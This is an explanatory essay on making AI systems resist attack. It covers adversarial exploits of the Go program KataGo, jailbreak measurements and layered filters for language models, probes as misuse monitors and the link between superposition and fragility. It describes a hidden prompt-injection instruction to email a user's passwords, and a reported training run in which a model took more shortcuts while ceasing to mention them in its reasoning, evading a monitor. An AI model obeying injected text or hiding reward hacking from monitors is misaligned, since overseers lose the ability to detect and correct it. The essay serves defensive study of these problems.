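KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with these rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against it, using 8% as much computing as was used for the defence, the attacker won 92% of games with only a slight variation on the old trick. They also found a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training, but another ring attack still won 56% of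 its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched very deeply before each move.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran an arms race. They trained KataGo against the attacker, then the attacker against the new KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at a very deep level of search. They then trained a new attacker from outside the arms race, using less than 5% of the defended program's computing. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096. So the arms race made the program harder to beat, provided it searched enough positions per move.

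The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to evaluate. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program using a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals but lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it. The original attacker, which had not been trained against a program of this kind, still won 2.5% of its games.

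With the network's design largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against themselves. If both players have the same blind spot, neither will exploit it, so a program can become superhuman without ever learning to judge a ring. Its strength comes from the kinds of position that arise when both sides play sensibly.

This is strong evidence that skill alone doesn't bring robustness, but weaker evidence that robust Go programs are impossible. Defending against any one known attack took little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might work. But finding the attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. The researchers also suggest training programs against a population of different opponents, or letting a program keep learning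 while under attack.

None of these ideas yet lets a program do what a beginner can. Once someone explains the ring trick, a beginner can watch for rings of any size or shape, anywhere on the board. After nine rounds of training against the trick, KataGo still lost to new versions of it that looked almost the same to people.

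## Can language models be made to resist manipulation?

In Go, the rules limit what an attacker can do and everyone agrees on who won, but people who try to protect language models have neither advantage. Rando and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and restated it at a 2026 conference under the title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They warn that another decade of research may achieve little, because attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on image classifiers.

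Besides the missing limit on what an attacker may type and the vagueness of the word "harmful", it isn't obvious which successful attacks should count. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also retrain it, and allowing that in the image tests would have made them pointless. There is also no fixed set of inputs. Researchers test an image classifier on pictures they kept out of its training. Language models train on text from much of the internet, and developers rarely publish exactly what they used, so outsiders can't tell whether a test is new to the model.

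Prevention is harder because adversarial training needs a strong attack that a computer can run repeatedly. Such attacks are hard to automate for language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed in small steps, and nobody can write "harmful" as a formula. Human experts therefore still find many of the strongest attacks, and developers mostly train models to resist known attacks.

Resistance to manipulation is harder to measure because the judge is usually another language model. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a near-perfect score because the judge misses the same bad answers as the filter.

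Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much the measured success of attacks depends on how answers are judged. They sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven small open models. A simple rule that searched for refusal phrases gave success rates of 16.8% for one Llama model and 40.8% for a later one, while a language model that judged the content gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted many refusals with curly ones as successful attacks. The success rate remains uncertain even with the language-model judge. Across all seven models, it rated 29.1% of answers at least partly harmful but only 2.6% fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates.

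Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that a dangerous answer can consist of parts that are harmless on their own, so even defining this rule is hard. They recommend working on narrower problems that researchers can define exactly.

### Training models to refuse

The basic defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This often works when people ask directly. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests, plain harmful requests never succeeded against four of the seven models. It works much less well against people who try harder. Anthropic's 2025 report *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which Claude, with no other protection, blocked only 14% of advanced jailbreak attempts.

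Later training can also undo some of the protection. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They allowed up to ten attempts per request. Of their three attacks, the one that used the fewest resources succeeded on every request to the earliest version and on 50% of requests to the next version, which had been trained on example answers. The rate rose to 67% and then 90% after two further stages of training.

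### Putting filters around the model

To address this, Anthropic added filters called Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models trained on synthetic conversations, using a written set of rules about what to allow. In the first system, one filter checked the user's request, another checked the answer as the model generated it, and either could stop the conversation. With both in place, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%.

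The filters raised the computing needed by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In the paper on the first system, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic also offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

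In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system so that one filter reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This took more compute, so they put a lighter filter in front. Suppose the light filter uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the strong one uses 3, and the light one passes on a tenth of conversations. Checking 100 conversations then takes 100 + 10 × 3 = 130 units instead of 300. The light filter can raise many false alarms because a flagged conversation gets a second check rather than an immediate refusal. In the final version, the light filter is a probe on the protected model's own activations, which takes almost no compute to run.

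Testers tried to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, and each of those answers scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
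|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap filter, then a strong one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a strong filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system clearly costs less and refuses only one request in 2,000. The gain in security is less certain because it is inferred from the single vulnerability that testers found. If the final system were no better than the separate filters, we would expect testers to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

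The rewards program also missed some weaknesses. Expert testers outside the program used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the version that combined a filter that uses little compute with a strong one.

Even so, this is good evidence that layered filters make serious misuse much harder. Anthropic's approach is also close to what Rando and colleagues recommend, since it narrowed the problem to one kind of harm, eight questions and a marking scheme.

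### How current models do

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports less reassuring results from a broader test. Franco tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and later added Fable 5.1. Another model ran the attacks automatically. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

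Franco tried two kinds of attack on all three models. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to break. However, Franco used a different attacking model against it, which may explain part of the difference.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges have to agree.

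| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 did best under every rule, partly because it gave no answer to 44% of the attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8, and an empty answer can't be harmful. When the models did answer, the stronger kind of attack succeeded about equally often against both, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 might therefore lose much of its lead if Anthropic made it answer more often.

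Franco did not test the filters and monitoring that companies add to their products, which would lower these rates. Without these protections, an automated attacker can still get harmful answers from all the models tested.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

A company that publishes its model's weights can't rely on filters, because anyone can run the model without them. It can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to extract. A developer can also try to remove information from a trained model, but Rando and colleagues warn that the information may remain in the weights even when the model no longer outputs it.

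Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge. For example, a developer may want a model to know virology but nothing about biological weapons. Removing knowledge should work better when it is rare and the model can't easily work it out from other things it knows.

Once a model's weights are public, an attacker can also try to teach it what its developers left out. Testing whether a model resists this is harder than testing it against jailbreaks, because the tester has to consider changes to the weights as well as to the prompt. Rando and colleagues note that this often means searching over a thousand times as many numbers.

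### Guarantees for text

Randomized smoothing, which gives image classifiers their guarantees, has a counterpart for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides a random part of the prompt, asks the model whether it should refuse what remains, repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. An attacker who changes a word can affect only the rounds in which that word is visible.

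Suppose a prompt has 100 words, each sample shows 10 of them, and 95% of samples lead to a refusal. If an attacker changes five words, about 42% of samples will contain at least one changed word. Even if none of those samples lead to a refusal anymore, 53% of all samples still will, so the majority verdict can't change. With six changed words, 48% of samples could change, which could leave only 47% leading to a refusal, so the guarantee no longer holds.

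Cheng and colleagues give a looser condition, which appears to be a mistake. In this example, it would certify the verdict against changes to 24 words. But with 24 words changed, about 94% of samples would contain a changed word, so the attacker could reverse nearly every vote.

In experiments, the method reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. Its guarantee is much less useful against people, because it shows only that the system would treat very similar prompts in the same way. Someone who writes a jailbreak can choose all 100 words of a prompt instead of changing five words of an existing one.

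### Limiting what hidden instructions can do

Unlike jailbreaking, prompt injection often has an exact test of success. Designers can also defend against it without relying on the model to recognise an attack, by limiting what the system can do in response to text it reads.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the notes from Friday's meeting to Bob. One model sees only this request and writes a plan to find the notes, look up Bob in the user's contacts and send the email. A second model reads and summarises the notes, but it can't send anything or change the plan. Ordinary software carries out the steps. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the system won't send the passwords, even if the instruction fools the second model.

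The attacker can still corrupt the summary, so Bob may receive false notes. The design also fails when the right action depends on the text's content. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever the boss asks for in their latest email, nobody can write the plan in advance, and a hidden instruction may look just like a real one. The system could ask the user to approve each risky step, but people who see many of these requests may stop reading them. This approach can give firm guarantees for some tasks, but it makes others slower or impossible. It doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

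### Two proofs of impossibility

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Ideally, such a defence would leave safe prompts alone, make every unsafe prompt safe, and be continuous, meaning that a tiny change to a prompt would cause only a tiny change to the rewrite. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no such defence can have all three properties if the possible prompts form one connected space.

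To see why, suppose prompts are points on a line from 0 to 10, where each number measures how harmful the model's answer would be and anything below 5 is safe. The defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged, including 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999. If it is continuous, it must also leave 5 unchanged, even though 5 is not safe.

This failure isn't alarming, since the defence could turn every prompt with harm above 5 into one at 5, and no answer would be worse than borderline. A stronger theorem shows that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through, but only if harm rises steeply enough near the borderline. Suppose that for each unit of distance from a borderline prompt, harm rises by 3 units in some direction and the defence can remove at most 2. At a distance of 0.1, harm is 0.3 above the limit and the defence can remove only 0.2.

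Most practical defences don't meet the theorem's conditions. A filter that refuses prompts isn't continuous, because it lets through a prompt that scores just below its limit and blocks one that scores just above. Bhatt and colleagues list discrete classifiers, output filters, safety training and human review among the defences their theorem doesn't cover, even though their introduction gives input classifiers as an example of the defences they have in mind.

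Text isn't continuous either, since no prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". Bhatt and colleagues separately show that, for finite sets of prompts, a defence that makes everything safe must sometimes give two different prompts the same rewrite. This is hardly a problem, because a system that refuses two different requests for a bomb doesn't need to keep them distinct. Filters usually fail because they misjudge which prompts are harmful.

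A result from cryptography applies more closely to real filters. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts or answers can be computationally infeasible. Companies want to spend little on filters, so a filter usually has less computing power than the model it protects. In principle, a message could be encoded so that the model has enough computing power to decode it but the filter doesn't. The filter would then have no practical way to tell it from a harmless message.

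Anthropic's system fits this description, since it used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to help protect Sonnet 4.5. But a proof that such messages can exist doesn't show that today's chatbots could decode them and still give useful answers. Some known attacks make models less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks related to those that had beaten the earlier filters, and found that Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other.

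A developer could also make the filter as powerful as the model, or have it block anything it can't read. Both are possible, but the first is expensive and the second would cause more false refusals. The theorem also assumes that the filter has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Ball and colleagues conclude that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. If they are right, developers can't make a model safe with outside filters alone and will need to build some of the protection into the model itself.

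### Making attacks expensive

Security engineers often rate a system the way safes are rated, by how much effort a break-in would take. They call this effort the work factor and try to raise it above what the attacker would gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to jailbreaks. If an attack succeeds on the first attempt against one model and on the tenth against another, a test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses and report how many it needs to succeed on half the requests.

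They compared Qwen2.5 models with half a billion and 7 billion weights. The attack that used the most computation needed 20 trillion operations against the small model and 400 trillion against the large one. The attack that used the least needed 8 trillion and 23 trillion. A sensible attacker would use the one that needs the least, so breaking the larger model takes less than three times as much computation, and a modern AI chip can do 23 trillion operations in less than a second.

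However, a model can appear more robust by this measure just because it is bigger. The larger model has 14 times as many weights, so it takes about 14 times as much computing to run. This accounts for most of the 20-fold rise in the computing needed for the compute-intensive attack.

People's time may add more to the cost of attacking a well-protected system than computing does. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At $50 an hour, their work would cost about $87,000. This would deter most people, but perhaps not a well-funded group that wanted a weapon. If someone publishes a working attack, everyone else can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

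Any estimate of the effort needed to break a defence also holds only until somebody finds an easier attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers designed attacks for 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The more harm a model could help to cause, the harder it needs to be to attack, so a filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. In November 2026, ten months after the paper on its improved filters, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers it uses to detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation, from his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part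 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Amodei writes in the essay that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that the right choices can make them very small.

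## Does progress on one problem help with the other?

Filters can stop many attacks, but they don't make the model itself any harder to fool. Some interpretability researchers suspect that superposition makes networks both easy to fool and hard to interpret. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has room to keep separate.

### How packed features could make a network fragile

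When the directions a network uses for different features overlap, the presence of one feature slightly changes the readings of others. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps with those of 1,000 other features, so that one unit of any of them moves the "cat" reading up or down by 0.05. This rarely matters for an ordinary photograph, which contains only a few of those features. Their effects partly cancel, and the network can remove what is left by subtracting a small constant from the reading.

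An attacker can change all 1,000 features at once. If each changes by only 0.02, in whichever direction raises the reading for "cat", the total effect is:

*1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1*

The reading is now as high as it would be if the photograph showed a cat. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, but the small changes are now to features inside the network as well as to pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that the errors can build up, because false features in one layer become inputs to the next.

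Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in their toy networks, and that it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition explained the vulnerability of real networks, since there were already good explanations that didn't involve it.

Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 30 toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. When features were rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to fool. Gorton and Lewis then trained new networks on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. These networks stored fewer features, and in the pair the researchers compared in detail, the robust network's features overlapped about half as much as the ordinary network's. So in toy networks, more packing makes attacks easier, and training against attacks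 reduces packing. But the robust networks were often harder to fool than their packing would predict, so which features overlap probably matters too.

Overlap could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks on data in which certain features tended to appear together. This led separate networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one worked on another. When features appeared independently, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the networks had enough room to keep every class separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

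### Evidence from trained networks

Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because that would require a full list of its features, so Gorton and Lewis used the error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute. They compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. With the same number of dictionary entries in use, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. We would expect this if those versions represented fewer features, and Gorton and Lewis could not think of another cause. Another possible cause is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not features are in superposition.

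A strong attack also raised the average number of dictionary entries active in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attackers push on many features at once. A weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the amount of packing by adding a narrow layer just before a vision transformer's final step, where it chooses a class. When the layer had only two numbers to represent CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but it fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten numbers, one for each class.

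The 0.16 is an average over successful attacks, so attacks still worked when there was little overlap to exploit. The network with two numbers also classified poorly, getting 59% of ordinary pictures right compared with 89% for the one with ten. But Stevinson and colleagues found a similar effect without the narrow layer, by strengthening a common training penalty on large weights. The activations then varied mainly in 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

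Some researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had no features to pack together, but small changes to the images still fooled it.

### If neurons are readable after all

If Cammarata is right that most neurons don't mix unrelated features, such mixing can't be the main reason image classifiers are so easy to fool. His retrained InceptionV1, which has a readable last layer, would allow a direct test. If it is as easy to fool as the original, attacks on the original probably didn't exploit the mixing of features in its neurons.

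The proposal could still be right about other parts of a network. Linsefors expects packing in the residual stream even if the neurons are free of it. Directions also have to overlap at the final step of a language model like Llama 3 8B, which chooses among more than 128,000 word-pieces using a stream of 4,096 numbers. Stevinson and colleagues measured overlap at this kind of step, though in image classifiers. A network could therefore have perfectly readable neurons and still be vulnerable because of overlap elsewhere.

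Removing superposition might also make a network less capable. Superposition lets a network perform like a much larger one, so Gorton and Lewis think that if it is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network would have to lose some of that capacity. This would fit the loss of accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training, although the competition between visible and faint patterns could also explain that loss.

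### Robust networks are easier to read

Older studies found evidence that making a network robust also makes it easier to interpret. Researchers can draw a classifier's gradient as a picture that shows how much the score for a class would rise if each pixel were brighter. For an ordinary classifier, the picture looks much like static. Tsipras and colleagues, among others, found that it tends to follow the shapes a person would pick out if the classifier has been adversarially trained. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar result for the network's internal features, which corresponded more closely to things that people recognise. Both results make sense if adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns too faint for people to see.

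The finding about gradients has held up in image classifiers, and Stevinson and colleagues cite further supporting papers from as late as 2023. The autoencoder results from ResNet18 also suggest that robust networks are easier to decompose. But a gradient that outlines a dog shows only which pixels matter to the answer, not how the network combines them. It is also unclear how much this helps with language models, since this kind of adversarial training is hard to do with text.

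### Probes as safeguards

The clearest practical link between the two fields is the use of probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect misuse. Probes need very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word-piece. A separate filter with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

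Cunningham and colleagues tested their best probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information. About 1.4% of the attacks got past it, almost as few as got past a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the filter worked better together than alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. In Anthropic's final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to a stronger filter.

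Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports an overall error of 2.64% for its selected probe, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same prompts. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

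These overall scores weight a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so they hide large differences in how many attacks each system missed.

| Type of attack | Standard probe missed | Selected probe missed | Gemini 2.5 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations with several turns | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
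| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The standard probe failed on long prompts because it had learned from short ones and took a weighted average over the whole prompt. Suppose ten word-pieces in a row score 5 for harm and 100,000 harmless ones score −1. A simple average is almost exactly −1 and would miss the harmful request. The selected probe instead averages ten word-pieces at a time and keeps the highest result, which here is 5. This can cause false alarms, because a long prompt has many stretches that could score high by mistake. Another design that Kramár and colleagues tried flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

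A newer probe detected cyber misuse better than a language model did. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained the probe on over a million labelled excerpts from conversations between users and AI agents. It keeps a running memory of the conversation and updates its score at every token. When each monitor was set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful excerpts, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra chip slowed the monitored model's output by only 0.6%.

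Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks on their company's model, Beam, and estimated that the probe would cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But attackers cannot adapt to the new defence in a replay. A probe is itself a learned classifier, so attackers can fool it, just as they can fool the model it protects. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

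Training these probes means finding a pattern in the activations that separates harmful examples from harmless ones, which doesn't require knowing how the model produces or uses that pattern. The probes are good evidence that access to a model's internals is useful for security, but they provide little evidence about whether breaking the model down into features and circuits would help as well.

### Training a model against its monitor

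A developer with a good monitor may want to use it in training, by penalising the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of them. After training with the penalty, the monitor raises only 20 alarms. The model may now cheat on 25 tasks, with the monitor still catching four in five. Or it may still cheat on all 100, with the monitor catching only one in five. The penalty is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favour the first, and the developer can't tell them apart by counting alarms.

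A developer can cause the same problem without using the monitor in training. If it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, that version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one whose bad behavior the monitor is worst at detecting.

In October 2026, Google reported a case of this involving written reasoning, the text that a model produces as it works through a problem before answering. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this text. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model.

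During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied only on the reasoning would have missed that growing share, and the drop in discussion could have made the penalty look effective. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion.

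This was a single small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy helps keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, but developers then need another way to discourage the shortcuts they find in it.

The Google result concerned written reasoning, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with activations. A model can leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning and still take it. Removing all trace of the shortcut from the activations may be harder, because the model may need that information to take the shortcut. But a probe detects only the patterns it learned from its training examples, and further training could change how the model represents the same information. Alfano and colleagues say it is an open question how well their probe would work if developers used its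 scores for optimisation.

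## If a network were fully described, what would still be missing?

Suppose interpretability research produced a true and complete description of a large language model, including every neuron and every way the neurons affect one another. People would still have to understand the description, use it to predict what the model will do, decide which behaviour they didn't like, and change it.

### Understanding the description

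The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons. A description with twenty words on each would run to 26 million words and leave out the connections. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year. An AI would probably write the description, as AI agents already do for single neurons at Goodfire, and people would ask that AI questions, so they would be relying on one AI's account of another.

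The best evidence that people can learn something new from a network's insides comes from AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

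Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred and the ones it rejected. They looked for directions that were stronger at every step of the preferred continuation than in the rejected ones, and favoured directions that used few activations, so that each would capture a single idea.

They then tried to teach each candidate idea to an earlier copy of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in positions illustrating the idea. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 candidates.

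Each of the four grandmasters first looked for the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each idea. They then saw the continuations AlphaZero had calculated for those positions, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before seeing the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, one from 0 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

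In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that advance, the same sacrifice loses. Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but this example surprised the grandmaster, whose score on this idea rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

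The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied equally odd positions that shared no common idea. After a dozen strange moves, a player may just start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think top players are less prone to it because they look for such moves anyway. The scores may also understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a more familiar one. But the researchers kept only ideas they could teach to another program, so the result doesn't show that people could learn the rest of what AlphaZero has learned.

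Schut and colleagues also found the ideas hard to put into words, and they warn that their descriptions may not fully capture them. If the grandmasters learned something, it was closer to a skill than to an explanation they could pass on.

According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. The lesson from chess may not help him much, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and scientists have to explain their methods to one another.

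Krenn thinks, however, that new tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. This is also the best reply to the claim that a full description of a network would be useless to people. No engineer can hold a whole airliner in mind, but a company can understand one because the plane divides into systems with limited connections between them. If networks divide up in a similar way, closing the gap between description and comprehension is a matter of effort and resources. If they consist largely of exceptions that interact with one another, part of the gap is mathematical, because no shorter description exists.

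### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists who use a network to study something else may not need to understand the network itself. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2020) that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model.

Sullivan's simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin moves just because it is in the minority. You learn the same thing about segregation whether you run the model with real coins or with a computer program you have never read. But you do need evidence that real people move house for this reason. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

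She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need attention.

The second network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a test in someone's records is little help in predicting whether they will develop it. This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes it a less certain guide to what causes disease.

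The third network was given dating-site photographs of two people, one gay and one straight, and had to identify which was which. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also picked up on grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. How much we can learn from each of the three networks depends on the evidence outside it.

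This argument about science is convincing, but a network's insides still matter. To discover that a network relies on grooming, someone has to find out what it responds to. Sullivan accepts this, and thinks rough methods are often enough, such as highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. She also grants that opacity can prevent people from understanding the network itself. That may not matter to a dermatologist, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is deceiving its users, because the network is what they are trying to understand.

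### Predicting what the network will do

When the grandmasters tried new positions, they had to predict AlphaZero's moves, which is harder than seeing the point of a move afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, called for a similar test during the debate over Cammarata's essay. He said that people who understand an AI should be able to predict its thoughts.

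This standard is attractive because a prediction made in advance can't be adjusted to fit what happened. It would help with stories like the one linking rapeseed flowers to broccoli, which sound plausible once you know what the neuron responds to. Someone who really understood the neuron's history could predict, before looking, what else would make it fire.

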